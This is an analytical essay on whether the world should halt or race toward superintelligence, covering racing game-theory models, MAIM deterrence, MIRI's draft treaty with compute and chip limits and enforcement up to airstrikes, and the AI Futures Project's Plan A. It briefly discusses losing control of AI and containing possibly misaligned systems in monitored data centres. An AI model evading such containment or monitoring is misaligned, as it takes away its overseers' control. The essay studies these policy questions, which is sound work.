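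On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (AsiaOne, 2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. In eleven months, Amodei has gone from seeing no way to get China to stop to saying that governments should try. He still seems to expect alignment to take much less time than MIRI expects, and he would keep building if China did not join.

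Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. He told investors in a letter of 24 November that superintelligence would arrive in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year, and it is betting on Anthropic. A worldwide halt would probably cost both men a lot of money, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

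### How much safety does a lead buy?

Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead makes a race safer has an older mathematical counterpart in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

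A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its project would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

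s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the leader can take full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the most the runner-up could gain by abandoning safety. With a tenth of that lead, it takes a tenth of the precautions, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead is safer than a narrow one. The main results concern the other conditions of the race. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1, which means that the full range of talent matters as much as the full range of precautions.

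| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams does too in nearly all conditions. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

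The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Teams without this information take a moderate amount of care. This is a problem for a treaty because inspections would reveal some of the same information. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would resume racing with a better idea of their positions.

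Armstrong and colleagues don't give the teams in their model the option of not building at all, so the model cannot show that a halt is better than a race. It also assumes that any team could make its system completely safe by taking enough precautions. This assumption favors racing, since MIRI's main objection is that nobody knows what those precautions would be.

Halt advocates can also argue that the American lead falls short of Aschenbrenner's own standard. He wanted a two-year lead, and estimates of the present one run from two to ten months. The United States could not spend all of that time on safety, because it would still have to finish ahead of its rivals. The remaining time would help mainly if alignment needs only the year or two that Amodei has in mind.

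Supporters of racing can reply that policy could lengthen the lead. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their secrets far better, and Amodei wants tighter chip controls. Both measures might work, but they would have to do so within the few years that short timelines allow. A rival that saw the gap widening would also have more reason to act before it was too late.

### The Manhattan trap

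Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on that last problem. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They then argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

If a state races to build superintelligence, a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the state's data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The racing state avoids this danger only if its rival hasn't noticed what is at stake, can't see the project or expects to win. But a rival that hasn't noticed what is at stake isn't racing, so there is no need to hurry. A project of this size is unlikely to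 stay hidden, as even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, so the racing state has no time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem. A rival can keep pace by stealing the research if its spies can get in, and shutting them out gives the rival more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman's evidence that states would attack is thin. They reason mostly from incentives and add a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to force. But Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least initially, and notes that his AI forecast coincides with the dates when some analysts fear an invasion of Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

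The conditions that would give one country a decisive advantage would also make AI harder to control. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain such an advantage. A country could gain one only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave engineers the least time to develop ways of controlling them. If control failed, the country that built the system would face something stronger than its own armed forces.

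Even a controlled superintelligence might defeat the purpose of winning. Whoever commanded it would have a decisive advantage not only over China but also over Congress, the courts and everyone else in the United States. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would restrain that person or group. Katzke and Futerman doubt it, particularly if a small group had built the system in haste and secrecy.

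None of this applies to someone who wants only a modest military edge from AI, but a modest edge is a much weaker reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman don't expect concern for humanity to stop governments from trying to build superintelligence. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally fatal, they will build it. By the same reasoning, they would stop if an agreement lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

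That is why they describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating even when the other cooperates. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather cooperate, but only if the other does too. In their example, both countries get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side will cooperate, cooperating is better when

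10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which is true whenever q is above one in nine. On these numbers a very leaky inspection system would do.

But the choice of numbers determines the result. They make winning alone worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint, and Aschenbrenner would surely put winning higher. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), to which Aguirre contributed, also uses a mathematical model to examine whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The answer must depend on how dangerous those countries think superintelligence is.

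### A game between two countries

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two countries each choose whether to halt or race. Whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability p, which can vary, and that catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries. A mutual halt is worth 0.7 to each. Winning the race with a controlled system is worth 1, and losing to a rival's controlled system is worth 0.2. If both race, each wins half the time, so each can expect 0.6 (the average of 1 and 0.2) multiplied by 1 − p, the chance that the winner keeps control.

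| | If the rival halts | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from halting | 0.7 | 0.2(1 − p) |
| Payoff from racing | 1 − p | 0.6(1 − p) |

At p = 0.1, if the rival halts, a country gets 0.9 by racing and 0.7 by halting. If the rival races, it gets 0.54 by racing and 0.18 by halting. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.54, although both would get 0.7 if they halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Aschenbrenner's expectation that a treaty would not last.

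Above p = 0.3, a country that races alone can expect less than 0.7. As Katzke and Futerman argue, both countries will then halt if each expects the other to. They will still race if each expects the other to race. A country therefore needs some confidence that its rival will halt, but less as p rises. It must be about 71% sure at p = 0.4, 50% sure at p = 0.5 and 23% sure at p = 0.7. Which dilemma governments face depends largely on how likely their leaders think they are to lose control.

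Inspection can rescue an agreement in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both countries have promised to halt and one of them considers a secret project. With probability d, the other side catches it early and an open race begins. Otherwise the cheater finishes alone. Cheating then pays

(1 − p) × [0.6d + (1 − d)] = (1 − p)(1 − 0.4d),

and the halt holds only if this is no more than 0.7.

| Chance of losing control (p) | Payoff if nobody detects the cheating | Chance of early detection needed (d) |
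|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0% |

The less leaders fear losing control, the stronger verification has to be. In this game, governments that put the risk at MIRI's threshold of 10% would be right to want an agreement and to distrust one without inspections. Advocates can make up for weak inspections by convincing leaders of the danger, or for complacent leaders by improving inspections, at least up to a point.

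Inspections cannot deter cheating if leaders place too little value on a halt. A government that values a mutual halt at 0.5 instead of 0.7 would cheat at p = 0.1 even if it were certain to get caught, because an open race is worth 0.54 to it. Certain detection also fails to deter cheating at p = 0.1 if it comes so late that the cheater's head start gives it a three-in-four chance of winning the open race. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is justified in this case, and it explains why treaty drafters care so much about how long a secret project would take.

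The game also assumes that both governments see the same risk. If American leaders put p at 0.4 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.1, the inspections have to be good enough to deter China, because it is less worried. The more worried side may still refuse to halt if it doubts that the other side is worried or that inspectors would catch it cheating.

A third country could undermine the agreement even if neither party cheats. Suppose p is 0.1 and an outsider has a 20% chance of building superintelligence during the halt. Honouring the agreement is then worth about 0.6. If a cheater could still beat the outsider, the inspectors would need an 84% chance of detecting cheating early, instead of 56%. A deal between the United States and China would therefore have to restrain other countries too.

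Repeated play makes a halt easier to sustain. If inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a secret project each year and the project takes three years, they have a 58% chance of finding it before it finishes. That is just above the chance needed when p = 0.1, though a discovery in the third year might come too late. Cheating would also put the two countries' dealings outside AI at risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' work suggests another correction, because p is unlikely to stay the same in a race. If an open race raised p from 0.1 to 0.3 because both sides cut corners, a cheater would have more to lose from discovery, and a 42% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

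Amodei's December position makes sense in these terms. He would accept a mutual pause, so he thinks the best choice depends on what China does. But he considers Chinese participation very unlikely, and a country that is nearly sure its rival will race should race too unless it sees an extreme risk of losing control of AI. He could therefore disagree with the halt advocates about what to do now even if he shares their view of the danger.

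### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

Some strategists favor deterrence over either a race or a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the major powers to threaten to sabotage any AI project that would upset the balance between them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reject the pursuit of a monopoly on superintelligence and deny that they are calling for attacks. They think states already have the means and the motive to threaten each other's projects, and that careful diplomacy could turn this into a stable arrangement. Their strategy relies on the same vulnerability that Katzke and Futerman see as a reason not to race.

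MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime in which countries deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage may arise by default. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or the secret corruption of a rival's models, and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat worked, countries would avoid provocative projects and nobody would have to carry out the sabotage.

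Deterrence appeals to people who want a halt because it requires no treaty. But each side still has to find the other's projects without inspectors, and every government has a reason to hide and fortify its data centres. A treaty can specify which training runs it forbids, whereas under MAIM a government has to guess which project will provoke an attack, and its rival has to guess whether a new data centre is a bid for dominance. A wrong guess on either side could start a war. In April 2025, David Abecassis of MIRI published a reply on the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

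Deterrence also provides no way to end the standoff. Hostile governments might hold each other back for years, but they would have little reason to share safety research or agree on when somebody could safely continue development.

Sabotage could still be useful as a penalty inside an agreement. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in a 2023 *Time* article, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, in which he wanted the parties to a moratorium to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Suppose that in the two-country game, a cheater who gets caught loses its project and ends up with 0.3, instead of the 0.54 it could expect from an open race. At p = 0.1, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 56% to 33%. The threat has to be believable, though, and it does nothing about undetected cheating. Katzke and Futerman think such measures would rarely be necessary, because rational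 governments that understood the danger would not want to cheat. The game supports this view only when leaders see a high risk of losing control.

RAND, an American research institute, advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open instead of choosing a strategy yet, partly because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*. One of RAND's recommendations is to develop technology for verifying possible agreements. A government that later chose deterrence over a treaty would need some of the same technology, because it would have to find a project before it could threaten it.

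## What would the agreement forbid, and how would it be enforced?

Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement as a treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on their reasoning and on precedents from earlier arms control. Article I bars every member from building superintelligence "by any means". The draft's legal definition of superintelligence is AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The other articles restrict things that inspectors can count or visit, mainly training runs, chips and research.

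### The limits on training

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

A developer planning a run in the middle band must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility. Either inspector can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. The technical body can also exempt particular activities, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, from the agreement's restrictions, including the ban.

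The separate limit for older models is a concession to the fact that many are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running a model they have already downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from improving it much.

The ban covers training runs much smaller than today's largest. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do than how much compute goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore chose a compute limit at which they expected no danger,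 given the algorithms of 2025.

### Why sixteen chips?

The draft requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility, because a ban on large training runs would be hard to enforce if people could hide the hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

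In practice, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second during training. The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of its chips.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 79 years | 7,900 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
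| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could do enough computation to require approval in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the banned amount. Scher and colleagues instead assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles their speed, and run at half their theoretical maximum. The times then fall to 7.3 days and two years. A patient government could wait two years, though that would be slow for a company.

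The protection is weakest for older models. Sixteen chips at the slower speed reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, so a small group could further train a powerful model with public weights up to the limit without using a monitored facility.

The other way around the chip limit is to link many small clusters. Sixty hidden groups of 16 chips would have almost as much computing power as the 1,000 chips in the table, which reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The draft forbids linking clusters like this. Current methods also waste a lot of computing power when chips are far apart, but they could become more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, suggests that inspectors could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by lowering the 16-chip limit, though a lower limit would require searching many more buildings.

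Even the present limit of 16 chips is ambitious. Article V gives members 120 days to bring every cluster above that size into a declared facility, but according to an appendix, the search for those between 16 and 100 chips is expected to take two years.

### Can existing systems stay in use?

The agreement lets people go on using current AI. Companies keep ownership of their chips and may run existing models for customers, as long as inspectors can confirm that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. If inspectors can't confirm this, the chips must be switched off until they can.

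This permission depends on a judgement that is quickly becoming outdated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw little danger in letting people run existing systems, because those systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Barnett repeated the judgement a year later, although his category of dangerous systems includes any that can substantially help to develop more dangerous ones. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated at Anthropic in November seems substantial.

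If current systems can do forbidden research, governments already have to police their use as well as training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so the 16-chip limit would not catch someone who had stolen a model. Deleting the model would not solve the problem either, because nobody could prove to a rival government that no copies remained. A treaty signed in 2027 might have to withdraw the strongest models from some uses, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

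### Why the agreement restricts research

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² FLOP after

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

Anyone could then train it on 16 unmonitored chips in 18 days, without permission. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the thresholds every year and search for smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

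Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. An approach unlike current AI might need so little compute that the thresholds would become useless with hardly any warning.

More recent estimates are mostly faster than threefold.

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, within a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.
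- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from the later stages of training.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
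|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 2.6–6.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 1.1–1.7 years |

The highest figures deserve the most doubt. MIRI's method fits a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute. Epoch AI warns that such lines are often based on only a few models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Companies also tune their models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Still, threefold now looks low. If research continued at its recent pace, the gap between the thresholds would more likely last two years than four.

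The compute needed to reach a given level of capability might fall more slowly under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. In its experiments, replacing an older design with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern is general, a cap on the size of training runs would itself slow the fall in compute. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the pattern may not hold for runs a million times larger. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. A cap on compute would not stop companies from improving their data, and it would give them more reason to, since efficiency would be the only way left to build a better model.

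The thresholds already allow more capable models than they did when MIRI was writing. Between August 2025 and December 2026, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 4-fold at the slow rate and more than 20-fold at Epoch AI's rate. A new model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would now match one that took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then. Negotiators would have to start from a lower limit to forbid what the agreement was meant to forbid.

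The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI across scattered chips or to evade the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body divides this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must ban. Members may not fund, publish or teach anything in the banned class. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal.

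### Who decides, and what happens to outsiders?

The United States and China would initially run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed and could admit more members later. Either government could veto decisions of the technical body, which would maintain the thresholds, the list of approved techniques and the boundaries of banned research. Other countries could join the agreement and make recommendations, but amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed.

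Mutual vetoes make sense between governments that distrust each other, but they make it hard for the rules to keep up with technology. Algorithms keep improving, so a government that blocked every change would gradually weaken the ban. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

The veto causes a more serious problem for enforcement, because it weakens the agreement's procedures against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. The Council must approve each challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. While the Council has only two members, either government could veto an inspection on its own territory or a formal finding that it had cheated. A veto would look suspicious, though, and both governments would have their own intelligence services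 to consult.

Members may not normally sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. Companies in those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet, so the main reward for joining is the right to own AI chips. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because its disputed status complicates membership and its company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips. Taiwan already accepts the principles of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and allows inspections, though it isn't a party to the treaty.

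A member can leave with twelve months' notice, but must first give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country that seized its own monitored data centres could move much faster than North Korea did, since 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month.

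Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because they think good monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough, and because people benefit from using AI. They also mention a compromise in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

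### From a complaint to an airstrike

Enforcement begins when a member that suspects another of cheating asks it for an explanation. The accused member must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Council can order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come before any use of force.

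The last step is "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take such action against another member or a non-member, without waiting for the Council. It must use no more force than necessary, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate.

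The agreement has no expiry date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the ban. The accompanying paper suggests that ending it should require progress on alignment, controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Formally, the ban ends when both Council members agree to raise the thresholds, so either member could keep it in place indefinitely.

### How other drafts differ

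MIRI also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This treaty has the same thresholds but gives power to many more countries. A fifteen-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, decides most questions by majority, and no member has a veto. China and the United States could therefore be outvoted on whether to inspect their own sites. That would make inspections harder to block but would also make both governments less likely to sign.

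The book's treaty is more lenient with developers but stricter with researchers. Developers can start a medium-sized training run if the new international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. The research restrictions cover any work on AI beyond machine learning, and the agency may monitor former AI researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment.

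*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a much shorter draft. It bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires regulation above 10²¹. It does not restrict research, but members would meet every year to review the ban. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, they would have to lower the ban's threshold to 10²¹ FLOP within three years to keep prohibiting the same capabilities.

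| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight starts at | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Existing models above the ban | Stay in use | Stay in use | Illegal to own or use |
| Research | Narrow restrictions | Broad restrictions | No restrictions |
| Who decides | The US and China, by consensus | Fifteen countries, mostly by majority | All members, then an agency still to be negotiated |
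| Last resort | Force | Force | Reports to the Security Council and peaceful settlement |

The rule on existing models is probably now the least practical part of the 2023 draft. It forbids possessing or using any system above the threshold, which would outlaw most of the AI that people use at work.

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Among other limits, it would forbid certain AI abilities, such as improving other AI systems. Such a rule targets the danger more directly than a compute limit does. But AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so regulators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as AI improving AI.

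Some campaigners want middle powers to start a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. These countries couldn't inspect American or Chinese data centres, but they control much of the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, the chipmaker TSMC is in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. Together they could cut off the supply of new chips. They couldn't remove chips already installed, and Taiwan, which depends on American protection, would find it very hard to stop supplying American companies. Such a coalition could push the United States and China towards an agreement, but could not adequately replace one.

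### Could enforcement start a war?

An agreement that authorises airstrikes could cause the kind of conflict it is meant to prevent. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a country outside the agreement would treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war. The attacker also judges its own evidence, which may be wrong. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

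False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 500 suspicious sites in the world and one hides a real project. If intelligence agencies spot the real project 90% of the time and wrongly accuse each innocent site 1% of the time, they would raise about five false alarms for every true one. A government that bombed on suspicion alone would usually hit the wrong target, so the slower steps before force are very important.

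Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack programmes they consider intolerable, with or without a treaty. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think written rules make such attacks safer, because everyone knows in advance what will provoke one and when it will stop.

This is a fair argument for clear rules, but the precedents are all attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. They suggest that the United States and China could together stop a medium-sized country. If one of the two cheated, a strike on its data centres by the other could escalate disastrously, so the realistic penalty is that the other would resume its own programme.

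The risk of war under an agreement also has to be compared with the risk without one, since a race or a standoff under MAIM could end in an attack too. Leaders who believe that superintelligence threatens their survival will consider force with or without a treaty, but a treaty gives them other things to try first. However, it may also lead a government to attack a project it would otherwise have ignored, and nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

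### Does it need a surveillance state?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown, also requires governments to track AI chips, and critics raised the same objection to it in July 2026. Some called it a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and storage sites must register and accept inspections, which is tedious for the industry but hardly affects anyone else. An H100 AI chip costs around $40,000, so no ordinary phone or laptop contains anything like one.

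The reply works well for chips. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and the US government introduced identity checks for some AI chip customers in January 2026 without much public alarm.

MIRI's agreement would also monitor people. Officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place foreign auditors in some organisations. This would involve few people by the standards of mass surveillance. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. But it would be a serious intrusion for those people, and an authoritarian government might welcome the excuse to watch other scientists too.

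Monitoring researchers and monitoring computers are partly alternatives. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the share would be around 0.1% after four years. Then a government that had left researchers alone would have to consider monitoring ordinary computers. People who dislike surveillance therefore have some reason to prefer restrictions on a few thousand specialists, if the restrictions slow progress.

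### Does it concentrate power?

The draft agreement would give two governments control over who may own AI chips, how many the world produces and which medium-sized models anyone may train. A Chinese inspector could refuse an American company's training run for commercial reasons while claiming to be cautious. Other countries would have to accept these terms or do without the chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, they expect that between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. By comparison, giving these powers to two rival governments that can veto each other seems like a fairly mild concentration of power.

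The comparison is persuasive for anyone who thinks obedient superintelligence is likely soon. But people who expect AI to advance gradually, with many companies at a similar level, would see the agreement as creating a monopoly where none existed. The agreement's safeguards are also the easiest part to lose. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it, and the same could happen to MIRI's draft. Guaranteeing smaller members a share of computing power would reduce the danger, as would a right to appeal refused training runs, which the draft lacks.

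### What happens to legitimate science?

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend these only on the grounds that they are necessary. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scientists have also restricted their own research. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

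Dangerous AI research is harder to separate from safe research than it was for the biologists at Asilomar, who could name the experiments they feared. A method that trains a medical model on less data may do the same for a general one, and a more efficient chip saves electricity in every data centre that uses it. The draft leaves such cases to officials, who would probably forbid too much, since they would lose little by refusing safe research and a mistaken approval could be catastrophic.

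The restrictions could also slow the alignment research that the halt is supposed to make time for. Alignment researchers often need to try new ways of training a model. Above 10²² FLOP, they could use only techniques already on the approved list, and a method that made models more honest might also make them more capable. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations but has no comparable provision for new alignment methods. If the halt is meant to allow decades of alignment research, this clause should be one of the first to change.

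## Would a slowdown be enough, or must development stop?

Under MIRI's agreement, AI would stay about as capable as it is today while people worked on alignment. The AI Futures Project shares MIRI's forecast and many of its fears, but its members want the world to build AI as capable as the best human experts, stop there for several years, and have those systems work on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

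### Plan A and the alternatives

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is an imagined history of the years to 2040 in which the American government makes good decisions while other governments follow their own interests. It calls this course Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that *AI 2040*'s individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening.

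In the story, the United States and China declare their chips, move them to data centres the other side can inspect, and briefly stop training new models. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Under Plan A, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek continue to build and sell AI. They must publish their algorithms, which removes much of the reward for inventing better ones, but they keep their models' weights secret. Most progress then comes from adding chips. Tom Davidson, who criticises the plan in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, accepts that this is probably safer than relying on better algorithms. Very large models can reason in text that people can read, while smaller models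 of the same ability might have to reason in numbers that nobody can interpret.

In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of AI systems then work on alignment inside guarded and closely monitored data centres, which should contain them even if some are misaligned. Around 2040, once convinced that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of starting a catastrophe. Superintelligence follows soon after. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, adds that this last step could wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advised it.

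The same authors also describe Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their preferred version, in which governments stop making AI more capable, take several years to plan a safe way forward, and then resume. This version is closer to a delayed Plan A than to MIRI's halt, which has no planned end and could last for decades. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one of the authors said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

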